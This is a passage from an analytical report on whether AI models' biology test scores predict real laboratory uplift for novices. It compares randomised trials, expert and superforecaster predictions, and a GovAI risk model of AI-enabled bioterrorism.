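Human experts may not give in to a panel for the same reason a language model does. The nine experts in SaferAI's follow-up moved closer together after their discussion, and the measure of spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. The same drop would occur if each expert had simply moved a quarter of the way to the average, but good arguments could also have produced it. The experts' written explanations don't show which happened. Fewer than 1% of them mention the panel's average or feedback, compared with about half of the language models' explanations.

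## Scores and forecasts checked against outcomes

Experts, whether in a Delphi panel or working alone, can all agree and still be wrong. Finding out requires comparing their work with something outside the test. In biology, researchers have compared models' scores on questions with how much the models help people in a laboratory, and have compared experts' forecasts with what happened.

### Trials of novices

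The largest laboratory trial came from Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. The tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A computer randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025.

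*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison without a laboratory, in which 57 novices answered questions and did computer tasks from eight biology test sets.

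| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Groups | 77 with AI, 76 without | 5 with AI, 5 without | 47 either with or without AI, 10 who alternated |
| Outcome | Finished three core laboratory tasks | Finished a three-day laboratory task at the first attempt | Accuracy on the test sets |
| With AI (%) | 5.2 | 60 | About 17 |
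| Internet only (%) | 6.6 | 20 | About 5 |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Not calculated | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The Los Alamos study recorded three successes with ChatGPT and one without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three, but a laboratory check confirmed the product for only three of the four and two of the three. Experts also advised anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

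Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. This is still a large effect, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. But the same ten people answered the questions on six of the eight test sets, so the result is weaker evidence about novices in general than you would expect from a total of 57 participants. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online.

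In the Active Site trial, instruments measured whether a sample passed, and the staff who assessed it did not know which group it came from. This leaves much less room for opinion than an answer key does, but experts still chose the tasks and set the pass marks. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level to allow for constraints in the experiment.

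Only four people with AI and five without it finished all three core tasks. The interval for the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without) is so wide that AI could have cut success to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Other results suggest a small benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes, with "some confidence", that there was no large effect.

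### What the gap says about the questions

The two bigger studies used models of the same generation and the same kind of comparison group. AI made novices about 3.4 times as accurate on questions but only about 1.4 times as successful at laboratory tasks, and the upper end of the interval for the laboratory estimate is below 3.4. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but it is the best public evidence on whether question scores predict practical performance.

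If the gap is real, the answer keys could still all be correct, and the fault would lie in what the questions leave out. The bread question gives the water temperature as 70 °C. A beginner with a flat loaf may not know that temperature matters and may never mention it, so a model that answers the question perfectly could still fail to help. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that experts write biology test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A high score then shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it can teach a beginner.

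In one of Zhang's test sets, a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The advantage of AI disappeared, with participants scoring 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave participants information they would otherwise have used a model to find. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally gave participants incomplete instructions and some models refused to answer.

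### Other explanations for the gap

The laboratory trial may have been too small. Its designers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With the actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 17%, about a quarter of the time. The power was low partly because novices found the tasks much harder than expert estimates and pilot tests had suggested.

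Another possibility is that the 2025 models were not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list before they started the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly. Only 12 of them then succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

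The original analysis counted anyone whose request included the right materials, even if it also included wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate of the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%). The higher figure may not apply to the others, because people who chose suitable materials and methods may also have been better in the laboratory.

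The lenient count is the same kind of mistake as a grading guide that accepts incomplete answers, and it made practical skill look like a bigger barrier than it was. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, also found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and gave poor responses to badly written requests. According to their analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This complicates the case against question tests, because a written test can include choosing materials from a list. SecureBio has a stake in this, since it builds several of the tests that the trial called into question.

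The novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures can help with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit from practice. In Zhang's study, which involved no laboratory work, novices with AI also did worse than the best model alone, scoring 25% on molecular biology questions compared with the model's 49%.

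A trial like this therefore measures a model and its user together. METR (2026), an article by one of the trial's authors, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Determined attackers could practise longer or build better tools around a model. But Active Site made the novices' job easier than an attacker's by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and letting people do the tasks separately.

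Only new trials can distinguish between these explanations, and trials are slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had used models made in 2022.

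Developers still often rely on written plans instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower on a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. No one tested the plans in a laboratory, so the result depends on that list, much as Amazon's study depended on its graders. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

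### What experts expected from the trial

Before anyone knew the trial's results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. They surveyed virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The main question was what share of each group would finish the three core tasks:

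| | Internet only (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Median of all 77 people | 12 | 27 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups.

The internet-only forecasts are estimates of how hard the tasks are for beginners, which a developer also has to judge when it has no novices to test. The virologists' median forecast was 30%, more than four times the observed success rate. Only five of 76 people succeeded, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. The whole panel's forecast of 12% may therefore have been about right, but the virologists' was too high. They knew the work better than anyone else on the panel, but seem to have forgotten, or never known, how hard it is without training.

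The experts' estimates erred in both directions, so lowering all of them would not fix the problem. Hong and colleagues report that novices without AI were much better at growing cells than expected. Experts had assumed that this task depended on knack and that people needed a mentor to learn it.

Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers came from the trial. These worked like seed questions, which usually number ten. The best-scoring fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The researchers reported this group's other forecasts separately but did not use the scores as weights. The group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel.

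This appears to be the closest published work has come to scoring biosecurity specialists' judgments of how difficult tasks are for novices. However, all 12 answers came from one trial, so one unexpected result could have made several forecasts inaccurate. The differences between the three groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The researchers consider that order robust but warn against using a single noisy result to draw firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

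### A forecast that missed by years

In an earlier survey, the experts made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They forecast when AI models would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched the team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

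The first panel underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, while the second expected too much of it in a laboratory. A forecaster who raised their expectations of AI after the first result would have done worse on the second. This pattern fits the idea that written tests and laboratory work measure different things, and that experts had assumed better results on one would mean better results on the other.

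In the first survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The o3 result met that condition, but it does not show whether 1.5% is right. The forecast was for 2028, and a year without such an epidemic would be consistent with both figures. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic before the record was 20 times as likely under a 0.3% risk as under a 1.5% risk.

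It is also unclear whether the experts would still say 1.5%. The panel that forecast the laboratory trial answered after o3 had matched the virologists, and its median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was broader and also covered $1 trillion in damage. The panels may just have had different views. Another possible explanation is that experts who imagine a capability arriving in the 2030s also imagine many other changes by then, which may not have happened if the capability arrives early.

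### Why one or two results cannot identify the best experts

The o3 result shows that the typical forecast was wrong, but not which of the 68 respondents are well calibrated. An expert who gave the event a 10% chance before 2026 may still be well calibrated, since one in ten events given that chance should happen. And if each respondent had a 10% chance of naming an early enough date by luck, about seven would have looked right.

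In the Classical Model, a single seed question provides little evidence of an expert's calibration. With one question, the calibration score can take only two values, 0.66 if the truth falls inside the expert's 90% range and 0.11 if it falls outside. Both scores are above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Two questions could be slightly more informative than one, because an expert who missed both in the same direction would fall below the cut-off. The Forecasting Research Institute considers it "likely" that models have reached a second capability on its list, giving good answers to long questions about biological threats, but this outcome is not settled. Both events could also reflect the same surprise, that models got better at biology questions faster than people expected.

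The resolved question and the risk estimate also cover different subjects. The question was about the speed of AI progress, while the estimate depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many could, and how far a disease would spread. A biologist could be poor at forecasting AI progress but good at judging those other factors, or the other way round.

### Turning test results into risk

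*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, sets out how to estimate risk from a capability result. It covers one threat, an epidemic that an individual or very small group starts with an engineered virus. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

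Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel finds attack plans written with its help satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic, with 90% ranges in brackets:

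| | Before (%) | After AI passes both tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15 (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0 (0.15 to 13) |
| Median of the 11 reviewers | 0.1 (0.01 to 1) | 0.6 (0.1 to 3.3) |

Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates would be twice as likely to try an attack once it looked easier. No test of an AI model could check this. Uncertainty grows with each such assumption. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

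The similar medians are weaker support than they seem, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Righetti acknowledges this drawback of giving them more information. The reviewers later saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own, as in a Delphi study. Even with this shared information, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same factor that did not overlap. At least one range in any such pair must exclude the true value, but there is no outcome to compare them with, so nobody can tell which. Righetti does not describe scoring the reviewers on questions with known answers.

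One part of the model can be roughly checked. Righetti's laboratory test sets its threshold at a gain of 10 percentage points, and the Active Site trial, which Righetti helped to run, measured a loss of 1.4 points. Because there were few successes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the threshold, even on tasks simpler than making an influenza virus. The trial doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 would also fall short, because they no longer make some of the mistakes that held those novices back.
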